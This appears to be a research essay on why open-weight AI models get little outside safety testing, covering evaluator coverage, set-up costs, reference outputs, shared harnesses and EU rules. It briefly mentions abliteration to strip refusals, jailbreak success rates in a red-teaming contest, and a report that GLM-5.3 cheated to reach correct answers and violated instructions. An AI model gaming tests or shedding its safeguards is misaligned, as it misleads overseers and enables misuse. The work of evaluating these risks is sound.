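The research organization RAND has reviewed how a much larger group of models was evaluated. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that open weights introduce risk factors that existing practices, which mostly suit closed models, don't account for. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and checked whether the evaluations of 37 open-weight model families from 2025 and the first four months of 2026 met them. Only one family met the four approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of the four.

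Poor tooling could have contributed to this result, but the count alone doesn't show that it did. A developer already has its own model running, so the obstacles outsiders face in setting it up can't explain why the developer leaves out a test.

Outside evaluators may also leave out a test after they have set up the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and warned that people can alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, for example by abliteration. But CAISI didn't test an altered version. It described its safeguards results as a lower bound because they measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts. Altering the model would have taken more work, but CAISI had already overcome the obstacles to running it.

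With only one successful family, nobody can estimate how success depends on ease of set-up. Suppose 12 of the 37 families were easy to run. Even if ease of set-up made no difference, there would be a 32% chance (12/37) that the successful family was one of them.

### Four public lists

Lists of published results give more direct evidence of which models outside evaluators choose to test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists each model whose time horizon METR has measured. NIST publishes CAISI's assessments, and Epoch AI maintains a hub of benchmark results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in early December 2026, has reports on 78 open and closed models. METR and Epoch mainly measure capabilities, Gray Swan measures misuse and the behaviour of agents, and CAISI does some of each.

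| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Access | Stated reasons for its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, to May 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking | Hosting providers | Limited capacity; priority for tests that inform assessments of autonomy risks |
| NIST (CAISI) | DeepSeek models including V4 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | Own cloud servers for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 before its weights were public | None given for omissions |
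| Epoch AI | Examples: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Mainly hosting providers | Leading models first; also the best downloadable ones |
| Gray Swan | Example: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | No route given on the tracker's main page | Aims to test each new frontier release |

METR's list has the clearest gap, because every model METR added from December 2025 to May 2026 was a closed model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, although DeepSeek released V3.2 and V4 in that period. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, asked how to gather new evidence when METR's last result for a Chinese model was from November 2025.

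The work of setting up models for testing may have contributed to this gap. For an open model, METR has to find a hosting provider that runs the model correctly and reliably and keeps no data, because many of its tasks are private. An unreliable API limited its earlier test of Qwen2.5-72B. But METR doesn't say that it skipped any model because it couldn't find a suitable provider. It lists three closed models that it hadn't measured (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and attributes gaps in its coverage to limited capacity.

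Much of METR's work is the same for open and closed models, so even a perfect hosting provider would remove only part of it. METR runs six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in total, which could in theory take about a day. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because METR first has to learn how the model behaves, choose suitable agent software and fix faults on a small set of tasks, and people review suspected cheating afterwards.

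CAISI doesn't seem to choose the models that are easiest to run. It chose DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came without a standard chat template, and Kimi K3, which is one of the hardest open-weight models to host. CAISI also does set-up work that it could avoid. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs, but downloaded GLM-5.2 instead of using Z.ai's API or another host. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

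Every open-weight model with its own assessment on NIST's list is Chinese. The American gpt-oss-120b has none, although it is far smaller than Kimi K3 and many companies host it. This suggests that ease of set-up did not determine CAISI's choices.

Several institutions often test the same prominent model. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is on NIST's list. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks and violated instructions in other tests.

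This concentration may be deliberate. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its July tests because they were likely the open-weight models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Testing such models repeatedly can expose errors in a single evaluator's set-up, but leaves less time for untested models.

Coverage also depends on the kind of test. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 on its test of how often agents cheat. Agents need working tools as well as a working model, so the extra set-up could be one reason for the difference. The agent test may also be newer or more expensive to run.

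Open-weight models appear in broad safety comparisons. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst in Gray Swan's tracker. In Gray Swan's November red-teaming contest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from a family whose weights Nvidia publishes, was the easiest of 24 models to break. Attacks on it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

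Another comparison, Artificial Analysis' new safety index, appeared on December 1. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. Evaluators can run refusal tests like these through an ordinary API, so they can cover many models without hosting them.

A model can be listed even when the test didn't work well. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing should give about 25%, Epoch AI measured 15% for both Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Epoch attributes such scores to poor formatting, because it gives no credit for answers that don't follow the required format. To measure these models' science knowledge, an evaluator would have to adjust the prompt or scoring for them, which adds to the set-up work.

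### Other explanations for gaps in coverage

CAISI's focus on Chinese models suggests that national priorities affect its choices more than set-up costs do. Political decisions can also exclude open-weight models altogether, and better software wouldn't change that. The US government's voluntary programme for reviewing models before release apparently leaves out both Chinese and American open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association.

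Most models on Hugging Face have few users, so evaluators have good reason to ignore them. Casper and colleagues say that evaluating the whole open-weight ecosystem is difficult because of its scale, the diversity of model designs and the constant arrival of new models. Only the diversity of designs is mainly a set-up problem. Even if every model ran with one command, nobody could examine millions of them in depth. But popularity is an imperfect guide to risk, because a little-known model with unusual training in biology could be more dangerous than a popular chatbot.

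Even small groups can afford short tests through an API, so price explains gaps in long agent tests better than gaps in short ones. Epoch AI takes some results from other organizations because running those benchmarks itself would be too expensive, but that expense affects closed models too.

According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3's custom licence lets other organizations run the model on their own infrastructure. But Moonshot AI requires large hosting providers to reach a separate agreement with it. If they don't, evaluators that depend on hosting providers, such as METR, could test the model less.

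Most benchmarks are in English, according to *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*. An evaluator who wants to test a model made mainly for Spanish speakers may have to write new questions, even if the model runs without problems.

Several of these causes can affect the same model. A small developer's model may have an unusual design, few users, no hosting provider and instructions in a language the evaluator can't read. The table lists possible ways to distinguish each cause from set-up difficulty.

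| Explanation | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| National priorities | Whether institutes in different countries choose different models that are equally easy to run |
| Lack of interest | Whether outside tests increase after a neglected model gains support in a standard engine |
| Price | Whether free computing leads to tests of neglected models that already run easily |
| Licences | Whether models with similar software support but different licences receive different coverage |
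| Language | Whether evaluators neglect easy-to-run models when no test exists in the model's main language |

Some of these comparisons could still mislead. Engine developers may add support for a model because interest in it is growing, and outside tests might have increased anyway. A funder could avoid this problem with an experiment, for example by choosing 40 neglected models and publishing working set-ups for 20 of them, selected at random. If evaluators tested ten of those 20 models in the next six months and only two of the others, the difficulty of setting them up would probably explain the neglect. If they tested two from each group, lack of interest would be a better explanation.

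It would also help if evaluators recorded which models they considered, how long they expected each to take to set up, and which they abandoned and why. The estimates matter because a long expected set-up time can deter an evaluator from trying a model at all. Published lists don't show whether a missing model was one that nobody wanted to test, one that looked too difficult, or one that an evaluator spent three weeks trying to run.

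### How much coding agents help

AI coding agents can now do some of the work of setting up a model. In Li, Petrovic and Park's 2026 study of popular small models on Hugging Face, agents got 97.3% of the models to run, up from 88%. This is good evidence that agents can fix many ordinary faults, but some of the agents' programs loaded a different model or produced meaningless text.

Models with new designs are harder to test because an engineer may have to rewrite their code for another library or engine. CAISI's PortBench measures a similar skill by having an agent rewrite a command-line program in another language. The table gives the average share of hidden test cases that each model's rewritten programs passed in CAISI's July 2026 report.

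| Model | PortBench score |
|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% |

Newer models are probably better at this. Even in July, the best agents could have produced a useful first draft of many programs. But PortBench is only indirect evidence of how well agents can set up language models, which are usually much harder to test than command-line programs. A rewritten language model could produce fluent text despite a subtle mistake like the one in DeepSeek's demonstration code. The evaluator may need enough hardware to run the original model in order to find the mistake.

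In the hypothetical 100-hour budget, an evaluator could test five hard models instead of two if an agent reduced set-up time from 42 hours to 12. If checking the agent's work took another 10 hours per model, the evaluator could test only three. For easy models, eliminating the 2-hour set-up would raise the number only from ten to twelve. Agents should therefore help most with models that are hard to set up but not especially expensive to run.

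Agents can do much less about other obstacles. An agent can find the right settings for sixteen GPUs, but the evaluator still has to get them. It also can't make a hosting provider offer an unpopular model or persuade a government to change its priorities. Faster set-up may mostly help evaluators test the same prominent models sooner.

No study appears to have measured how many hours evaluators save by having agents set up large, newly released models. A fair comparison with manual setup would include the time spent checking the agent's work and the cost of leaving GPUs idle during repairs. It would also compare evaluation scores, because an agent that gets a model running quickly but with the wrong chat template hasn't saved the evaluator any work.

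### When outside results arrive

Delays matter more for open-weight models because their developers can't withdraw them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that once weights are public, nobody can roll back every copy or make sure they all receive safety updates. An evaluator who finds a serious problem before release can ask the developer to delay or change the model.

Even well-resourced evaluators can take several weeks to assess a released model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and published the results on July 17, a month after the release. If people downloaded GLM-5.2 as often as gpt-oss-120b, it would have had millions of downloads by then, although many downloads are automatic or repeated.

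Some developers announce a model before they publish its weights. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is about ten business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for an outside evaluation. METR's usual process could take the full two weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation about nine weeks after the weights came out.

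The gap between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights was shorter, at eleven days. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at launch that outside developers couldn't yet inspect, modify or run the model. The restricted assessment by UK AISI and CAISI shows that outside evaluators can sometimes produce useful results during such a gap, even for a very large model.

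Evaluators who test a model before its weights are public avoid some set-up work because the developer runs it. But if they have only an API, they are limited to black-box tests and can't be sure that the hosted version will behave like the released weights.

The longer it takes to set up a released model for testing, the later any warning comes. If a safety test takes five days, an evaluator who needs two days to set up the model can report a problem after 7 days, while one who needs three weeks can report it after 26. A late warning can still lead hosting providers to add filters or withdraw the model, but it can't stop people who have already downloaded the weights from using them.

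## Remedies and who would pay for them

Much of the delay in testing a released model comes from work that many evaluators repeat. The developer could often do this work once for everyone. But the developer would pay for it and evaluators would get most of the benefit, so the developer may not do it even when the total benefit would far exceed the cost.

### What developers can publish

A developer that adds its model's design to a standard library saves evaluators from rewriting the code or trusting custom code. Adding it takes engineers' time at release and again whenever the library changes. Lee and colleagues found that only seven companies had contributed any code for their own models to llama.cpp, an engine for running models. The five that contributed most had business reasons to do so. Liquid AI, for example, makes very small models and recommends llama.cpp for running them. Developers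 seem to contribute when their customers use the engine, so they are least likely to do so for models with few customers.

A developer can also publish a container, which packages the engine with all its dependencies. This prevents failures like the one that broke DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and it takes little work because the developer already has a working installation. vLLM offers a container image for Kimi K3 and lists four types of GPU, including one from AMD, on which the set-up is "verified". The image's name can later point to different contents, so evaluators should record its digest, a fingerprint of the exact version.

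A container doesn't supply GPUs, and some university clusters don't allow Docker. Containers also don't guarantee suitable settings. For H200 GPUs, vLLM recommends tensor parallelism across two servers, but that arrangement left one early user almost no memory for conversations, although the user may have had a different version of vLLM.

Reference outputs are cheaper still. The developer publishes a set of conversations, the exact tokens its own software produces from them, and its service's responses to them. Evaluators can then check their set-ups against these.

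### How reference outputs catch a wrong template

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a real case. An engineer ran a version of Kimi K2 in vLLM and sent it about 4,000 requests from a test that Moonshot AI had published. Moonshot AI's own service had answered 1,286 of the requests with a tool call, and every call was valid. The engineer's copy attempted only 248 calls, of which 218 were valid.

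Moonshot AI summarizes such comparisons with an F1 score, which measures how well two services agree on when to call a tool:

F1 = 2*m* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of requests on which each service calls a tool, and *m* is the number on which both do. Even if all 248 of the copy's calls had matched Moonshot AI's, the score would have been 2 × 248 ÷ (248 + 1,286), or 32%. Moonshot AI expects at least 80% for this version of the model.

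Because a low score reveals a fault but not its cause, the engineer built the prompts outside vLLM and sent it the finished text, which fixed most of the failures. A correct prompt ended with markers that open the assistant's turn, but vLLM's prompts stopped after the user's message, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. For security reasons, vLLM passes a tokenizer only the options that the tokenizer names. Moonshot AI's tokenizer accepted the option that adds these markers but didn't name it, so vLLM dropped the option without an error message.

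With reference tokens, an evaluator could find this fault without running the model:

1. Build the prompt for a published conversation using the engine's template.
2. Compare the resulting token numbers with the developer's list, position by position.
3. Look at the first difference. In this case, the two lists would match up to the end of the user's message, and the developer's list would then have a few more tokens.
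4. Repeat this for conversations with several turns, tool results and empty messages, which use other parts of the template.

Building a prompt involves no randomness, so the lists should match exactly. The comparison takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

The last step would have exposed another fault in the same setup, which a test with single questions would have missed. When an earlier message contained a tool call but no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template copied the list's code into the prompt.

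Comparing prompts doesn't reveal errors in the parser. vLLM's parser required each tool call's identifier to have a particular format, and it discarded otherwise valid calls whose identifiers differed slightly. Moonshot AI's service avoids most such cases by correcting the identifiers in earlier messages before passing them to the model.

After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the F1 score was 83.6% and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 were still invalid, some because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with an "Enforcer" that limits which tokens the model can choose. A correct copy of the weights can therefore behave differently from the developer's service, and evaluators need to know which of the two produced the reference outputs.

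### Moonshot AI's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI developed this test into a public check of hosting providers, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which compares each host's responses to the 4,000 requests with those of the official service. It reports the F1 score and the share of tool calls that are valid. The latest published results appear to be from November 15, 2025. The table shows five of the hosts and two engines that Moonshot AI tested on both Kimi K2 Thinking and the September 2025 version of K2.

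| Host or engine | K2 Thinking: F1 | K2 Thinking: valid calls | K2 (September): F1 | K2 (September): valid calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fireworks | 73% or more | 100.0% | 80% or more | 100.0% |
| DeepInfra | 73% or more | 86.9% | 80% or more | 100.0% |
| Together | 73% or more | 84.6% | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% | 80% or more | 100.0% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80% or more | 96.7% |
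| SGLang | 73% or more | 95.5% | 80% or more | 73.1% |
| vLLM | 73% or more | 87.2% | 80% or more | 76.0% |

A host's good result for one model evidently doesn't guarantee a good result for another. A host can also score well on one measure and poorly on the other. All of Groq's tool calls for the September version were valid, but its F1 score was only 69.5%, so it often called tools when the official service didn't, or didn't call them when the official service did.

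The test can miss small faults. Moonshot AI's own service averaged only 76% on repeated runs of the K2 Thinking test, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Moonshot AI therefore set the pass mark at 73%. It gives exact F1 scores only for hosts that failed, so readers can't tell which others came close to failing.

Moonshot AI released a broader version with its K2.6 model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, which cover API settings, reading text in images, other image questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The programming check isn't public. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. The company has also promised a public leaderboard, and it gives hosts early access to models so they can fix faults before release.

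At least one host, Baseten, has used the verifier on Kimi K3. Its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* calls passing the test an "essential early milestone" and says the company reran it after later software changes. Baseten attributes most quality problems to the code that builds prompts and interprets output, not to quantization. Outside hosting companies, EvalScope's *k2 verifier* describes a version of the test, for a general evaluation harness, that uses the published half of Moonshot AI's tool-call test.

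None of the six checks measures refusals, for commercial reasons. Moonshot AI created the verifier after customers complained about tool calls and poor benchmark scores, which damaged the model's reputation. Few customers would complain if a host's copy refused slightly fewer dangerous requests, so reference results for refusals will probably have to be required by law or funded by governments or donors.

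Publishing such results would take some care because the prompts and any harmful answers could be dangerous. A developer could publish only whether its model refused each request and share the most sensitive prompts privately with trusted evaluators. It could also keep part of the test secret so hosts couldn't adjust their systems to pass it.

### What engine makers and hosts can do

Pape and colleagues want engines to offer a slower mode that always gives the same output for the same input. vLLM's batch-invariant kernels already do part of this. Such a mode would help an evaluator reproduce a particular harmful response, but it can't correct a bad default such as Ollama's repetition penalty.

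Hosting providers could disclose the engine, precision, template and default settings behind each model name. Disclosure would cost them almost nothing, though some may regard the details as trade secrets. Pape and colleagues also suggest that hosts attach a fingerprint to each response that changes whenever the system changes. An evaluator could then tell if two halves of a test had run on different set-ups, even if the host kept the details secret.

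Hosts need a reason to do this. Routers could give them one by sending more requests to hosts that disclose their set-ups and pass conformance tests, much as OpenRouter already favours hosts whose tool calls work. Developers can also give hosts a reason through their licences. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, for example, exempts use through "certified inference partners". If certification required hosts to pass regular tests of refusals as well as tool calls, a host that ignored faults that matter for safety could lose business. None of this would help with models that no company wants to host.

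### Writing a test once and running it on many models

Evaluators can save each other work by sharing tests. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness, makes this easier by separating a test from the model. An Inspect task has three main parts:

- The **dataset** contains the test items and, where there is one, the correct answer to each.
- The **solver** determines what happens to each item. It might add a system prompt, call the model once, or let the model use tools for many steps.
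- The **scorer** compares the result with the correct answer or asks another model to judge it.

With a shared interface, evaluators choose the model when they start a test, so they can run the same refusal test on a local copy, a vLLM server or a hosting provider by changing one setting. Running 20 tests on 10 models then takes 20 test programs and 10 connections, instead of the 200 programs needed if evaluators wrote one for each combination.

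However, Inspect usually sends messages to an engine or host, which applies its own chat template and parser. If either is wrong, Inspect will score the wrong output. Someone still has to get the model running, too.

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests for this harness. The UK institute created it with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and it had more than 70 tests by mid-2025. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how it works. Volunteers do much of the work, in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under a technical project manager. Each volunteer writes a plan for adapting a published test, which the manager and another volunteer review. Volunteers then review each other's code in pairs, and automated tests check for basic faults.

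The maintainers also run leading models on part of each test and investigate if the score differs from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because the original researchers often leave out settings such as the temperature. The check is useful but can be imprecise, because contributors often save money by running only 10–20% of a test or spending at most $100. On a 200-question test, a 20% sample is 40 questions. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or about 6 percentage points. A correct program could easily fail the check by chance, and a faulty one could pass it.

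UK AISI paid for the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups. Other evaluators benefit at little cost. Epoch AI, for example, built its GPQA-Diamond test on the version in Inspect Evals. Epoch also publishes its task definitions and, for most of its own benchmarks, logs of every exchange with the model. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of this work.

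### What evaluators should record

An evaluator can record a test's set-up in minutes while running it, but may be unable to reconstruct it a year later. How much they can record depends on their type of access. The table lists Pape and colleagues' recommendations and what would still be uncertain if evaluators followed them.

| Access | What to report | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Engine and version, exact model files and precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the prompt and template, optimization settings; a container or pinned dependency list if possible | Small numerical differences between runs |
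| One hosting provider | Provider, exact model name, date, all API settings, and any revision number or fingerprint | The host's engine, template and filters, unless it discloses them |
| Router | Router and API version, routing policy, the host and model behind each request if available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on | The same details for every host, and changes in routing |

Pape and colleagues say that evaluators should describe results as time-dependent when they can't keep the route or the model version constant. They also ask for the score on each test item, which lets another evaluator see whether two set-ups failed on the same questions. Saved responses are even more useful because evaluators can rescore them if the scorer turns out to be faulty, although they have to repeat the test if the prompt was wrong.

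Evaluation Cards, which researchers introduced in June 2026, collect such records from many sources. Each card combines information about a benchmark, a model and a test run. It shows whether basic settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different reports can be compared. The tool draws on more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Much of the collection is automatic, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form.

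*Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations were reported without at least one basic setting, and 93.9% were missing the temperature. It also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so readers usually had no other party's score to compare.

A complete card can still leave out the settings that matter most for an open-weight model. For tests that don't involve agents, the reproducibility check requires only the temperature and the limit on output length, so it wouldn't flag an Ollama score reported without the engine's name or its repetition penalty. Adding the engine, template and precision to the required settings would fix this, although even more results would then fail the check.

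Hugging Face has a simpler system called community evaluations. It stores benchmark scores in files in a model's repository, where any user can propose a new score and link to its source. This makes outside results easier to find, but how informative a score is depends on the records behind it. Work to integrate Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face was under way in June.

### Public money

Governments can pay for computing, which helps evaluators who know how to run a large model but can't afford the GPUs. Extra computing doesn't fix a faulty chat template, though. Shared services such as NDIF provide computing and also spare researchers the work of setting up the model.

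Maintaining the software also takes money. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues identified, 44 had received no updates to their main code for six months, and 43 of those were self-hosted projects. Even a widely used engine can struggle to find lasting funding. The company behind llama.cpp started with private investment, but Lee and colleagues argue that this couldn't pay for maintenance indefinitely. The company's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The engine is still open source, but its main developers now work for the company that hosts most of the models.

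Lee and colleagues propose public funding for engines and conversion tools. They cite a US National Science Foundation programme that already funds organizations maintaining open-source software. Public funding would pay for work that benefits every evaluator but that no single evaluator has much reason to fund. The grants would help safety testing most if they also covered neglected models and reference tests for refusals, since companies already have reasons to support popular models.

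### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, to prepare technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for companies that build the model into their products. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers don't have to prepare either kind of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify, because it restricts large hosting companies. The Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also excludes models with "systemic risks", a category for the most capable models, from this exemption. *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya,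 confirms that an open licence doesn't excuse such models from the Act's obligations.

The exemption for open-source developers covers some of the information that evaluators need most. Annex XII of the Act lists what the documentation for other companies must contain, including relevant software versions and the technical means of integrating the model. Open-source developers must instead publish information on the model's use, but Article 53 doesn't require this information to be enough to get the model running.

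Developers of models with systemic risks have further duties, including evaluating their models, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. This doesn't apply if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include activations, token probabilities and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

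The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) appears to accept publicly downloadable weights as one way to give evaluators access to a released model. A developer could therefore meet this part of the code with a model that few outsiders can run. Neither the code nor the EU AI Act requires developers to support a standard inference engine, publish a container or supply reference outputs.

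Enforcement is also recent. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information or access to models. Those powers help regulators but not academics who can't get a model to load.

### A duty to support other hardware

Lee and colleagues propose a more direct rule for the US. Developers of models above a certain size would have to supply scripts for converting the weights to standard formats and a tested implementation for at least one type of hardware that doesn't use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. These developers would then be responsible for the work of supporting their models.

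The rule would remove two obstacles, dependence on Nvidia and missing conversion scripts. It would help less with large models. vLLM already lists an AMD GPU as verified for Kimi K3, so the hardware requirement might change little for that model, which would still need a server that few evaluators have. The rule doesn't cover chat templates or parsers, so an implementation could pass a basic test and still produce misleading safety results. Requiring reference outputs would address template and parser errors at a much lower cost.

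### Objections

**Duties could burden small developers or discourage open releases.** This objection is strongest against duties that require continuing engineering work. A university group that publishes a model once may have nobody to maintain code for AMD GPUs two years later, and might withhold the weights if it were required to do so. A size threshold would protect many small developers, but neither size nor popularity reliably indicates how dangerous a model is.

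Cost is a much weaker objection to reference outputs. A developer has already written the program that builds its prompts, and can run it on a thousand conversations without a GPU. Recording the model's responses costs more, but the developer has to run the model for its own tests anyway. A sensible rule could require developers to publish at least these outputs with every major release, and use public funding to pay for code that supports other hardware.

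**Standard tools can spread one error to every evaluator.** Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own collection. Suppose three evaluators write separate tests, each with a 20% chance of a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If the evaluators instead share a tool with a 5% chance of a serious mistake, each result is more reliable, but the chance that all three are wrong rises to 5%, and their agreement would make the error look like a solid finding.

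Reference outputs have the same weakness, because they can reflect the developer's own mistakes, such as the one in DeepSeek's demonstration code for V3.2-Exp. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards run tests in both a reference implementation and a fast engine where feasible, and report the difference. For an important safety finding, it would also make sense for a second evaluator to use a different harness.

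A standard harness can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that such a harness is suitable for comparing models but may leave out features that a particular model needs. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the conversation. OpenAI recommends that reports state whether a test compares models, looks for the limit of a model's abilities or measures its safeguards. It also wants evaluators of its models to include a test with Codex, its own coding agent. This suits OpenAI commercially, but it is reasonable if many users run the models that way.

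Evaluators who change harnesses can limit the confusion by repeating old tests. When METR moved from its previous software to Inspect, it reported the change and retested models in the new set-up.

**Software that is easier to run also helps people who want to misuse a model**, though some remedies help them more than others. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one set-up that works well enough. Evaluators also need a record of the engine version, a fingerprint from the host and results that others can reproduce. Better records and reference results for refusals therefore help evaluators far more than they help criminals.

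Software support for cheaper hardware lets more people run a model privately, without a host's filters or monitoring. For popular models, volunteers and companies usually provide that support anyway, so a legal duty would mainly make it arrive sooner. For an obscure model with dangerous abilities, the difficulty of running it may offer some protection. But that difficulty also stops most of the evaluators who could discover the danger from testing the model, and a capable attacker needs to overcome it only once. In that case, funding a few trusted institutes to run the model would be safer than making it easy for everyone to run.
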